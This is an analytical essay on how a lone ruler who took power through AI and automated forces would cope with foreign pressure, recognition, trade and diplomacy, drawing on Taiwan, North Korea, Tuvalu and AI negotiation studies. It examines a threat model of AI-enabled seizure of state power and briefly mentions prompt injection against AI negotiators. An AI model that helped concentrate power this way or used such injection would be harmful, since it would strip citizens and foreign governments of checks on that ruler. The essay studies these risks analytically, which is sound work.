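### Whether foreign disapproval shortens a coup government's life

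Foreign armies have reversed very few coups. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists more than 490 successful and failed attempts since 1950. Foreign governments usually respond with statements, aid cuts or sanctions. The question for a solo ruler is whether these milder responses make a regime fall sooner.

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) studied how long leaders installed by coups stayed in power. They expected hostile reactions, from inside the country or from foreign governments and organisations, to shorten that time. They also examined whether the effect depended on how consistent the signals were, on relations before the coup and on the Cold War. They found tentative evidence that reactions by individual states had the strongest effect during the Cold War, and reactions by international organisations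 afterwards. If so, suspension by the African Union might now worry a junta more than a protest from one foreign government.

Results of this kind are hard to interpret because foreign governments can guess which coups will last. They may condemn a shaky junta freely but stay polite to one that looks secure, since they expect to deal with it for years. Condemned regimes would then fall sooner even if the condemnation had no effect. To test whether condemnation matters, a researcher would need to compare condemned and uncondemned juntas that looked equally likely to survive when foreign governments reacted.

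A later study, *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, examines whether foreign reactions affect what kind of government follows a coup. It uses Egypt in 2013 to show how little advice anyone could give with confidence. The American administration avoided calling the army's takeover a coup, aid continued, and democracy did not return. Condemnation might have pushed the generals back towards elections, made them more repressive, or changed nothing in a country that Washington considered strategically important.

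Foreign support does not reliably keep dictatorships in power either. After 1945, American, British and French sponsorship had no clear association with a dictatorship's survival. Soviet sponsorship did reduce the risk of collapse, apparently because Moscow made its clients adopt effective safeguards against military coups.

Timing seems to matter as well. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, reversing a coup often takes quick action, and the chances of success depend on how much support and control the ousted leader keeps. The Gambian crisis fits this advice. Haiti is an exception, since Aristide returned after three years away, but after that delay he needed a superpower's help.

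### A usurper with stronger forces

Haiti and The Gambia were easy countries to invade. Haiti's small army could not have stopped an American landing, and Senegal surrounds The Gambia except at the coast. Neither case shows what other states would do for an exiled president if the usurper could inflict heavy losses.

Automated forces would also remove the people through whom foreign pressure usually works. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* argues that outsiders can discourage a president's power grab by convincing officers that supporting it would cost them foreign aid. American pressure reportedly persuaded Brazil's generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022. After President Kais Saied's self-coup in Tunisia, Washington cut military aid only gradually, and only by half, which was not enough to change the army's mind. Automated forces would have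 no officers with careers or foreign bank accounts to protect, so the findings about past coup governments might overstate how much foreign disapproval would weaken an AI-run state.

A solo ruler could still want a way out, as Cédras and Jammeh did. Bargaining might be simpler, because nobody else in the regime would need an amnesty. But foreign governments would have to persuade the person with the most to lose, and could not turn to an impatient deputy if the ruler refused.

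Automation could also make foreign intervention easier. Clinton hesitated until the last moment because he did not want Americans to die for a country of little strategic importance. A government that could send machines instead of soldiers would have less reason to hesitate, and a solo ruler of a small country might face a neighbour with many more machines. An invitation from the ruler's rival could then give that neighbour a legal argument for an attack that carried little political risk.

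Nuclear weapons would make other governments much less willing to accept an exiled president's invitation to send troops, though they would not change who can legally issue it. If the country also had a permanent seat on the Security Council, the ruler's ambassador could veto any resolution that authorised force or endorsed the exiled president. The nearest precedent is Pakistan, where General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in October 1999, 17 months after the country's nuclear tests. The Commonwealth suspended Pakistan from its councils and the United States added sanctions, but no government proposed to restore Sharif by force. Pakistan's large conventional army would probably have been enough to rule that out even without nuclear weapons. Sharif went into exile in Saudi Arabia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States lifted many of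 its sanctions because it needed Musharraf's help in Afghanistan.

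## Taiwan and North Korea: trade without recognition, recognition without trade

Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and only 12 governments keep formal relations with it, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). Yet it exported a record $96.76 billion of goods in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). North Korea joined the UN in 1991 and has diplomatic relations with roughly 160 countries. South Korean central bank figures in NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* put its recorded imports and exports for 2025 at $3.13 billion, about as much as Taiwan exported each day in October 2026.

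Recognition is therefore neither necessary for large-scale trade nor enough to bring it. Taiwan and North Korea also differ in almost every other way, so it is harder to tell what does decide a ruler's access to the world economy. The most useful evidence comes from comparing each country before and after one condition changed.

### How Taiwan lost its seat

The Republic of China governed mainland China until it lost a civil war to the communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan. It had helped found the United Nations, and it kept China's seat, including a permanent place on the Security Council, for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat the People's Republic instead and to expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's ruler. Formally, the Assembly was deciding who represented an existing member, as it later did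 with Cambodia. Expelling a member state would have required a recommendation from the Security Council, where Chiang's ambassador had a veto.

Dozens of governments moved their embassies to Beijing over the next few years, and the United States followed on 1 January 1979. Taiwan's exports nevertheless grew from about $2 billion in 1971 to almost $20 billion in 1980. Inflation explains some of that, and world trade was also growing quickly, but Taiwan's exports grew faster than the world's.

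### The legal devices that replace recognition

When the United States withdrew recognition, Taiwan's government and companies might have lost their standing in American courts. Congress prevented this in April 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act, which extends to Taiwan any American law that refers to foreign countries or governments. The act also preserves Taiwan's right to sue, keeps existing treaties in force, and protects the property that Taiwan's authorities owned before recognition ended or acquired later. Under the act, Taiwan has kept its American property for more than four decades without the American recognition that Juan Guaidó needed to control Venezuela's bank accounts.

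The act also gave the work of an embassy to the American Institute in Taiwan, which is legally a private non-profit corporation. Taiwan's counterpart in Washington is called the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. Taiwan has about a hundred such offices around the world, which issue visas, help travellers and promote trade. They also sign agreements with their foreign counterparts. The two governments carry out these agreements without having to sign a treaty with each other.

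Taiwan's most valuable means of trading without recognition is its membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is open to any state or "separate customs territory" that runs its own foreign trade policy. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a name that lists its islands and leaves open whether they form a state. Other members must normally offer Taiwan the same tariffs they offer one another, and Taiwan can bring cases against them. It brought one against Canada, which does not recognise it, over duties on steel pipe, and a WTO panel upheld most of the complaint in December 2016.

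All these devices depend on other governments' consent. Congress had to pass the act, and WTO members had to approve Taiwan's application. They had agreed in 1992 that China should enter first, so Taiwan had to wait, and it joined three weeks after China. A legal device can let governments avoid a formal step they don't want to take, but only if they already want to deal with the place.

A solo ruler who took over an existing WTO member would not need this device, because the country would keep its membership. If foreign governments refused recognition, the ruler might still need something like the Taiwan Relations Act, and would depend on a foreign legislature to pass it.

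### What Taiwan still cannot join

Taiwan cannot join the UN or its specialised agencies. It lost its place in the International Monetary Fund in 1980, so it cannot borrow there in a crisis and relies on its own very large reserves. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while relations with Beijing were good, and has not received an invitation since. The UN's civil aviation agency and Interpol also exclude it.

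Taiwan's remaining allies ask the UN every year to include Taiwan. In September 2026 the ambassadors of five of them wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres (Focus Taiwan, *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations*, 2026). Days later the leaders of three allies raised the matter in the General Assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN*, 2026). Taiwan has also begun to build its own organisations. That month it launched a World Alliance for Disaster Management, which Taiwan's president called the first intergovernmental body Taiwan had founded in 55 years (Huljak, *A table, not a seat*, 2026).

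Exclusion from trade agreements hurts Taiwan more than its lack of votes does. New Zealand and Singapore signed agreements with Taiwan in 2013 without recognising it, but few other countries have done so. South Korea, by comparison, has free trade agreements with more than 50 countries. In September 2021 Taiwan applied to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that accepts separate customs territories. Existing members decide by consensus, and four years later they had not opened talks. Exclusion does little harm to Taiwan's chipmakers, because a WTO agreement already removes tariffs on chips in most major markets, but it does more harm to makers of plastics and machine tools.

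China also punishes governments that go further with Taiwan than it will accept. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in 2021 under the name "Taiwanese" rather than the usual "Taipei", Beijing downgraded relations and blocked Lithuanian goods. Such pressure can also reach meetings hosted by Taiwan's allies. Palau, one of those allies, hosted the Pacific Islands Forum leaders' meeting in 2026. People's Daily Online's *'Taiwan independence' fiasco* (2026), which gives Beijing's side, mocked Taiwan's efforts to take part and mentioned reports that some Pacific leaders had stayed away.

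### Why a new dictatorship could not copy Taiwan

Taiwan was a dictatorship during its first great export boom and when the US Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, so democracy cannot explain how its arrangements for trade without recognition began. It was under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and did not directly elect a president until 1996. Democracy probably does explain much of the sympathy Taiwan gets from foreign parliaments today.

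Taiwan's earlier standing mattered more. By 1979 the United States and Taiwan had been allies for 25 years, American companies had factories and loans there, and dozens of treaties were in force. Congress was preserving an existing relationship, so it could list what it wanted to keep. A ruler who had just seized power through AI would have no such relationship of their own, although their country might.

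Taiwan also has American protection. The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to making defensive weapons available, and the chance that American forces would defend the island has helped deter a Chinese invasion. Without that protection, foreign companies would have had less confidence in Taiwan's factories.

Finally, Taiwan makes goods that are hard to buy elsewhere. Two categories of technology goods made up 83 per cent of its exports in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces most of the world's most advanced chips. An AI-run state would probably have to import such chips. Customers this dependent on a supplier will press their governments to find a legal way to keep buying.

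A solo ruler might have an easier time than Taiwan in one respect. Taiwan lacks recognition mainly because Beijing claims the island and makes other governments choose between them. If no great power claimed the solo ruler's country, other governments could deal with the ruler without offending a country as important as China.

### What recognition gave North Korea

North and South Korea both joined the United Nations on 17 September 1991. North Korea votes in the General Assembly and belongs to the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, both of which exclude Taiwan. Taiwan belongs to the WTO and the Asian Development Bank, and North Korea does not.

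North Korea's treaties have given it protection. A 1961 treaty commits China to help if another country attacks, and a 2024 treaty with Russia requires each side to give the other military support, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Its embassies have been less useful. In 2016 the Security Council told member states to limit each North Korean embassy to one bank account. In late 2023 North Korea closed its embassies in Spain, Angola and Uganda, among others, and South Korea's government thought sanctions had left North Korea short of money to run them.

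The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after it tested a nuclear weapon. The sanctions mainly covered weapons and luxury goods until 2016 and 2017, when the Council extended them to ordinary trade. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, limited the oil that other countries could supply, and ordered those countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. China and Russia voted for all of these resolutions.

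### Trade before and after the sanctions

In 2016 North Korea's total trade was worth $6.5 billion, and coal and iron ore made up half of what it sold to China, according to the OECD's *Economic co-operation with North Korea* (2018). The new bans therefore covered its most important goods. The economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017, and limits on fuel imports hurt manufacturing, according to DW's *N. Korean GDP contracted by 3.5 percent in 2017*. In 2018, the first full year of the strictest sanctions, exports fell by another 86 per cent, The Japan Times (2019) reported.

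In 2018 China cut its purchases from North Korea much more than its sales to it. Brown, writing for the Korea Economic Institute of America, found that Chinese imports from North Korea fell by 88 per cent that year, to $195 million, and described this as tough adherence to sanctions Beijing had accepted. Chinese exports to North Korea fell by only 34 per cent, to about $2 billion. North Korea must have covered the gap of about $1.8 billion with some mixture of savings, credit, aid and unrecorded income.

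Kim Jong Un then cut trade further than the sanctions had. He closed the border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and trade fell by 73 per cent that year, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's trade down 73.4 percent in 2020* (2021). It fell again in 2021, as The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Shrinks... $713 Million, Down 17% Last Year* reported. The table shows both declines and the partial recovery. Different agencies compiled the figures, so small differences between years mean little.

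| Year | Exports | Imports | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $6.5 billion | OECD |
| 2017 | $1.77 billion | $3.8 billion | about $5.6 billion | DW |
| 2018 | $243 million | $2.60 billion | $2.84 billion | The Japan Times |
| 2020 | about $89 million | about $774 million | $863 million | The Korea Times, The Asia Business Daily |
| 2021 | $82 million | $631 million | $713 million | The Asia Business Daily |
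| 2025 | $470 million | $2.66 billion | $3.13 billion | NK Insider |

North Korea's trade with China is still recovering. It reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026 and was on course to pass the 2019 total of $2.79 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). A new road bridge over the Yalu River opened in October after standing idle for 12 years. But trade is only about half its 2014 peak, as Jones pointed out in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*.

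North Korea now sells China goods that UN sanctions still allow. The main ones are wigs and false eyelashes, made largely from materials that China sends for processing. Sales of tungsten, which the sanctions do not cover, are growing, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). These goods cannot replace coal. Chinese exports made up nearly $2 billion of the ten-month total, so North Korea still buys far more than it officially sells.

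### Arms, theft and labour

Most of North Korea's foreign income now seems to come from outside recorded trade. The largest source since 2023 has been Russia's war in Ukraine. A South Korean research institute with ties to the country's intelligence service valued the arms and troops that North Korea had supplied by late 2025 at about $11 billion, according to *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (Park, 2026). That is more than $4 billion a year, which exceeds all of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025. The institute expected the total to reach about $16 billion by the end of 2026.

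These figures are rough. The same institute had earlier estimated $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion for the period to December 2025 (Kyiv Post, *North Korea Earns 'Over $14 Billion' for Supporting Russia's War on Ukraine*). In April 2025, another South Korean institute put the benefits at $20 billion (NK News, *North Korea has earned estimated $20B from military support for Russia*, 2025). Russia has paid partly in oil, food and weapons technology, which are hard to price. Even the lowest figure is very large for an economy that the UN valued at $17.2 billion in 2024 and South Korea's central bank at about $25.3 billion (Kyiv Post, *North Korea Made Billions Arming Russia for the Ukraine War, Report Says*).

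Theft may have brought in even more in 2026. On about 29 October, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). It was the biggest theft of its kind ever, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the company TRM Labs, gives an unofficial estimate of $12.8 billion stolen since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

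A third source is the wages of North Koreans working abroad, mostly in China and Russia. The 2017 resolution required other countries to send these workers home by the end of 2019. In 2025 their labour still earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), a report by eleven governments. The state takes 80 to 90 per cent of the workers' pay.

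Theft is the closest a ruler has come to taking wealth from abroad without anyone's consent, and capable AI systems might make it easier. But the ruler gains less than the amount stolen. Within four weeks of the Binance theft, American officials had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, nearly half of the amount stolen. Pyongyang can use the rest only if it finds sellers willing to accept it, directly or indirectly, in exchange for fuel or machinery.

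Little of this income reaches ordinary people. The economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, but the market price of rice rose by 599 per cent between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Lim Soo-ho, who wrote the study that Park reported, called the boom "a temporary windfall in regime finances built on war profits and inflation tax". He warned that North Korea's arms factories would have no use if Russia stopped ordering weapons.

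### What the Kim family still needs from abroad

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has isolated it more thoroughly than almost any other modern government has isolated its country. North Korea is therefore a reasonable case for estimating the minimum a ruler must import. The closest thing to a test came in 2021, when, with the border shut, recorded imports fell to $631 million, or about $24 per person. Kim's government survived without visible challenge.

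North Korea survived its border closure with difficulty. Kim admitted in June 2021 that the food situation was "getting tense", and freight trains from China began running again the following January. A country can live for a while on stored fuel and spare parts, so two bad years do not show that it could manage for ten. Even in 2021, some goods still crossed the border, and China accounted for 95.6 per cent of the remaining trade.

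North Korea's current imports show what it cannot easily make. *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that fabrics and soybean oil were the largest imports from China in October 2026. China also sends flour, vehicles and smartphones, and has long supplied crude oil by pipeline. Russia supplies refined petroleum and medicines. Joung Eun-lee, a South Korean researcher quoted by AsiaOne, said that 96 to 98 per cent of North Korea's external trade is still with China, despite Russia's help.

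A solo ruler would need different goods from abroad. Kim governs through a party, a secret police and an army of about a million people, and he has to feed the soldiers and keep the senior officials content. Machines would not need cooking oil or imported cars, but they would need electronic parts that very few countries make, whereas North Korea can produce its own rifles and shells. An AI-run state might therefore need fewer goods from abroad than Kim does, but depend on fewer suppliers for them.

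North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very unlikely that anyone would send an army to Pyongyang, the way the United States sent troops to Haiti, but they are also the reason for the sanctions that isolate the country. The weapons do not fully explain the regime's survival, since it lasted more than fifty years before its first nuclear test. Chinese soldiers rescued it in 1950, and its artillery has threatened Seoul for decades.

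China does not want the North Korean regime to collapse, because that could send refugees across the Yalu and might bring American troops to the border. It was angry enough about the nuclear tests to vote for sanctions and enforce them, but it kept selling North Korea about $2 billion of goods a year. Few other dictators have a great power next door with such a strong interest in keeping them in office.

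### Goods, protectors and sanctions

Taiwan lost most of its diplomatic recognition between 1971 and 1980, but its exports grew about tenfold. It kept its factories and American protection, and it faced no international sanctions. Between 2016 and 2018 North Korea kept its recognition, its coal mines and Chinese protection, but the Security Council banned most of what it sold, and its exports fell by 91 per cent. Avoiding sanctions therefore seems to matter far more than recognition for access to ordinary trade.

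Two countries cannot prove a general rule, and the causes overlap. China could have vetoed every Security Council resolution against North Korea, so the sanctions depended on its willingness to let them pass. Recognition might also matter more for a country that had neither Taiwan's customers nor its American ally. Afghanistan's exports doubled in 2022 under an unrecognised government, which suggests that neighbours will buy coal regardless of recognition, but that trade was small.

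Buyers work harder to get around an obstacle to trade when they want what the seller has. American buyers of Taiwanese goods benefited from a special law. Russia needed artillery shells so badly in 2023 that it began buying them from North Korea in breach of resolutions it had voted for. Taiwan's trade is more secure because it has thousands of customers and a law protects its business with the largest of them, while the end of one war could ruin North Korea's arms trade.

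It also matters who the protector is. Taiwan's protector, the United States, is also the country whose financial sanctions do the most damage, because so much trade passes through American banks. A ruler with Chinese or Russian backing could probably avoid UN sanctions but not American ones. Nicolás Maduro had both countries' support and never faced Security Council sanctions, but he still lost his best oil market when the United States imposed sanctions on its own.

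A protector with a veto is most useful before the UN Security Council first votes on sanctions. In March 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the next month. Russia could not lift the sanctions themselves, because that would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

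## How few people can conduct a state's diplomacy

Tuvalu, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, runs six diplomatic missions, and its ambassador to the United Nations is also its ambassador to the United States. Much of a diplomat's work is reading, drafting and translating, which AI systems can do. A solo ruler might therefore manage a much larger country's foreign relations with a staff about the size of Tuvalu's. The minimum staff depends on which diplomatic acts require a person whom another government has agreed to accept.

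### What a ruler can sign alone

The main rules on making treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can negotiate and sign any treaty without showing proof of authority. Anyone else normally needs full powers, which the convention defines as a document "designating a person or persons" to represent the state. States can dispense with full powers if their practice shows that they meant to accept someone as a representative, but the representative must still be a person. An AI system could therefore negotiate every clause of a treaty, but a human would have to sign it.

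The rules on who can sign a treaty hardly limit a solo ruler, who would hold an office that needs no full powers (a document authorizing someone to act for the state). Two states can also make a treaty by exchanging letters. If the country concluded 300 agreements a year, the ruler would have to sign just over one each working day.

A head of state's signature can bind the country even if domestic law required someone else's approval. In June 1975 General Yakubu Gowon, Nigeria's military ruler, and Cameroon's president signed a declaration extending their countries' maritime boundary. Other officers overthrew Gowon the next month, and Nigeria later argued that the declaration was not binding because its Supreme Military Council had never ratified it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002. It held that other states need not know about a limit on a head of state's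 powers unless the country has properly publicised it.

The Court was applying Article 46 of the convention, which lets a state escape a treaty only if its consent manifestly broke a fundamental domestic rule about who can make treaties. Lawyers have not fully settled how Article 46 fits with Article 7. *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1996 article, calls this the most notorious of several open basic questions. A solo ruler's treaties would raise the problem less often than most, because no council or parliament would have the power to approve them.

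A head of state can also bind the country through a public promise, without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep the public promises of its president and ministers to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although no other state had formally accepted those promises.

A ruler cannot lawfully use an army to force another country to sign a treaty. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Article 51 similarly covers threats against the person who signs. The standard example is Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, who signed away his country's independence in Berlin in March 1939 after a night of threats from the German leadership. A frightened neighbour might obey such a treaty for years, but other governments and courts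 would have good grounds for ignoring it.

### Ambassadors and the governments that receive them

Embassies come under a different treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. The host government must approve a proposed ambassador in advance and can refuse without giving a reason. It can also reject any diplomat later, again without giving a reason. In 2015 Israel named Dani Dayan, a former leader of the West Bank settlers, as ambassador to Brazil. Brazil never approved him, and after months without an answer Israel sent him to New York as consul general instead.

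The rules of the 1961 convention imply that a diplomat must be human, though none states it explicitly. They protect diplomats from arrest, restrict the use of diplomats who are not citizens of the sending state, and give privileges to diplomats' families. An embassy could still use an AI system as equipment, and the rules that protect embassy buildings and archives would probably cover it, but a human would have to be in charge of the embassy. If the sending state has no diplomat in the country, the host may let a clerical employee handle administrative matters only.

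Two governments could agree to go further and exchange AI envoys, since diplomatic relations rest on mutual consent. But the government dealing with the ruler would have a reason to hesitate. Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* attributes the convention's success partly to "the effectiveness of reciprocity as a sanction". Governments protect foreign diplomats because their own diplomats abroad could be treated the same way. A ruler who sent only machines would have no diplomats abroad to face retaliation, so foreign diplomats in the capital would have less protection from the ruler's police.

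The ruler could not do all the ambassadors' work personally either. Video calls would help, but the United Nations prefers people to attend in person. After the United States denied visas to Palestinian leaders in August 2025, their president, Mahmoud Abbas, could address the General Assembly by video the next month only because members voted 145 to 5 to let him. Recording a speech would also not let the ruler vote on an amendment an hour later. A ruler who travelled constantly would be away from the machines and exposed to foreign courts.

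### How Tuvalu and Nauru manage

The latest edition of the UN's directory of diplomats at its New York headquarters is dated January 2023, according to the UN page *The Blue Book*. It lists two diplomats for Micronesia, three for Nauru and eight for Tuvalu. Tuvalu's eight include three married couples. The list for the United States runs to more than seven pages. In February 2023, Micronesia, Nauru and Tuvalu were among the 141 countries that voted in the General Assembly to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, and each of their votes counted as much as the American one. Thirteen members did not vote, most of them far larger than these three.

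Tuvalu has since halved the number of its diplomats in New York. *Le personnel de la Mission*, a staff list from the Permanent Mission of Tuvalu to the United Nations, includes eight people, but only four are diplomats: the ambassador, Tapugao Falefou, his deputy, and two secretaries, one of whom is also the legal adviser. The others are a climate expert, a personal assistant, a clerk and a driver. An earlier list, *Mission Staff*, had an adviser on a campaign for a fossil fuel treaty instead of the climate expert. That adviser had a private email address, while most of the staff had government ones, so Tuvalu may have borrowed some expertise from outside the government.

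Tuvalu opened its New York mission in 2001 partly because it had so few embassies, according to the mission's *About* page. A handful of people there can meet representatives of almost every government. Tuvalu's other missions are in Suva, Taipei, Wellington, Abu Dhabi and Canberra. It closed its Brussels embassy in 2022 and now covers Belgium and the European Union from Abu Dhabi. It also has eight honorary consuls, who are usually residents of the host country with other jobs. The honorary consul in London has served since 1996.

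Small states also share the work. The Assembly's main committees meet at the same time each autumn, so four diplomats cannot attend them all. The Permanent Mission of Tuvalu to the United Nations reported that Falefou spoke on the UN's budget on behalf of a group of Pacific island states on 13 October 2026. A solo ruler could save staff this way only if other governments were willing to join a group with the AI-run state.

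Nauru's experience suggests that influence does not require many diplomats. Larger governments want its UN votes and its decisions on recognition and embassies, which very few people can deliver. Nauru switched recognition from Taiwan to China in January 2024. In September 2026, under its new official name, Naoero, it became the ninth country with an embassy in Jerusalem, according to JNS's *Pacific island nation Nauru opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026). Lionel Aingimea, who is both vice-president and foreign minister, said that his country had voted with Israel at the UN 71 per cent of the time and that the share would rise, according to i24NEWS's *Nauru opens embassy in Jerusalem*.

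Microstates can keep their staffs small partly because they leave difficult matters to others. Under a 2023 treaty, Australia promised to help Tuvalu if another country attacked it, and Tuvalu agreed not to make security arrangements with other countries without Australia's consent. A solo ruler with disputed accounts in London or a case in The Hague would have more disputes to handle than a microstate does, and fewer allies to help.

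### A rough minimum

The table gives three estimates of how many human diplomats an AI-run state might need. All three assume that the ruler signs treaties and acts as foreign minister, and that AI does nearly all the research, drafting and translation.

| | Bare minimum | Tuvalu's scale | Twenty embassies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN in New York | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Embassies | 5 (5 with one each) | 10 (5 with two each) | 60 (20 with three each) |
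| UN offices in Geneva and Vienna | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Capital | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 84 |

The New York numbers in the first two columns are those of Micronesia in 2023 and Tuvalu now. The other numbers are assumptions. Each embassy in the first column has only one diplomat, so nobody is in charge if that person falls ill or the host country expels them. The second column allows for a deputy in each embassy, and for three people in the capital to receive foreign ambassadors and travel to talks. The third is a guess at what a middle-sized trading country would need. The numbers exclude drivers, clerks and guards, many of whom an embassy can hire locally.

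Even 84 people is far fewer than the thousands who work in a large country's foreign ministry. But the ruler would depend heavily on each of these people, and police machines at home could not supervise them abroad. Myanmar's generals lost the use of their country's UN seat because one ambassador refused to serve them. North Korea has tried to prevent defections by keeping some diplomats' relatives at home, but Thae Yong-ho, its deputy ambassador in London, had his wife and sons with him when he defected in 2016.

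### AI at the negotiating table

Some of the clearest evidence of AI in diplomacy comes from climate talks, which have grown too large for small delegations to follow. According to UN Today, the yearly UN climate conference grew from 30,372 delegates in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, and the number of official documents rose by 27 per cent. Three German ministries, including the Foreign Office, helped to build the tool NegotiateCOP for the November 2025 conference in Brazil. It uses language models to search thousands of submissions from countries, pick out demands and "red lines", compare positions and answer questions, according to *Small delegations, big impact* from Germany's development ministry (BMZ). In PBS's *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*, Johannes Jacob, a data scientist with the German delegation, named El Salvador and Ivory Coast among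 the countries the tool could help.

African negotiators have similar help. In July 2025 a group from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to set priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). *ClimateAction-AI*, an assistant from the African negotiators' expert group AGNES, writes briefs and suggests short remarks for delegates to make during meetings. Foreign ministries also use language models for routine work. US State Department staff use the department's own chatbot, StateChat, to draft, summarise and translate.

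All these systems support a human delegate. Most research on AI systems that negotiate by themselves has studied commercial bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. Every entry used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and bargained against every other entry over the sale of a chair, a flat rental and a job offer. There were about 120,000 negotiations, and either agent could walk away without a deal.

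Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, reached deals more often but got less out of them than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people bargained with the agents, and people and AI systems broadly agreed on which agents were pleasant to deal with. Some entries used prompt injection, which means planting text in a message that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction. If a ruler's envoys all ran on one model, they could all be vulnerable to the same attack.

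Later results are more impressive. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargained over supply contracts while each side had information the other lacked. They reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the available joint gains. They took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for a theoretically ideal bargainer. The paper also describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of employees. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. A government facing a solo ruler's stronger AI system would therefore have good reason to get one of its own or to insist on human negotiators.

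In the best-known earlier experiment, in 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players try to conquer Europe by making alliances that nobody enforces. It scored more than twice the human average. Its opponents did not know they were talking to a machine, but a solo ruler's negotiating partners would.

### Whether staff are what a ruler would lack

People who expect AI to solve the staffing problem can point to all of this. Small delegations do badly in large negotiations mainly because they cannot read everything or attend every meeting. If software can do the reading, seventeen diplomats could arrive as well prepared as several hundred. AI agents also bargain well, so human envoys might only need to deliver messages and sign what the agents had negotiated. The argument is already strong for preparation and drafting, and the models in use by late 2026 are far more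 capable than the one in the 2025 competition.

The opposing view is that one side cannot automate the other side's trust and consent. In the bargaining experiments, both parties had already agreed to negotiate, and the rules made any deal final. A solo ruler's hardest problem might come earlier, when a foreign government decides whether to meet an envoy at all. Better preparation also cannot remove a conflict of interests. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* describes an earlier app, NegotiateAI, that German developers made for the UN talks on plastic pollution. Those talks ended in August 2025 without a treaty because oil-producing countries would not accept limits on plastic production.

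Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of diplomacy. AI would probably let a ruler dismiss most of a foreign ministry, but it would help least with governments that understood the ruler's offer and did not believe it.

### Promises from a ruler without checks

A ruler who answers to nobody can sign a treaty and break it the next day. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders are more believable when backing down would hurt them at home. He called this political damage "audience costs". An elected leader who makes a public threat and then retreats may lose votes, so the other side has a reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies could therefore send clearer signals.

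Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that most dictatorships, like democracies, can make credible threats. A party committee or a group of generals can remove a dictator who embarrasses the country, provided its members can coordinate and foreigners can see that they might. In her data on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. A main exception was personalist dictatorships, in which one person controls the security services and no institution can remove him. An AI-run state would be an extreme case of this type, because if machines had replaced the generals, nobody could punish the ruler.

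Automated coercion could also make it harder for a solo ruler to signal resolve by allowing protests. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2013 that China's government shows resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, because they are risky to stop and could turn against the government. It allowed them in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, when it wanted to settle a dispute over an American spy plane. If machines could clear the streets at little risk to the solo ruler, foreign governments would learn nothing about the ruler's resolve from a protest the ruler had allowed.

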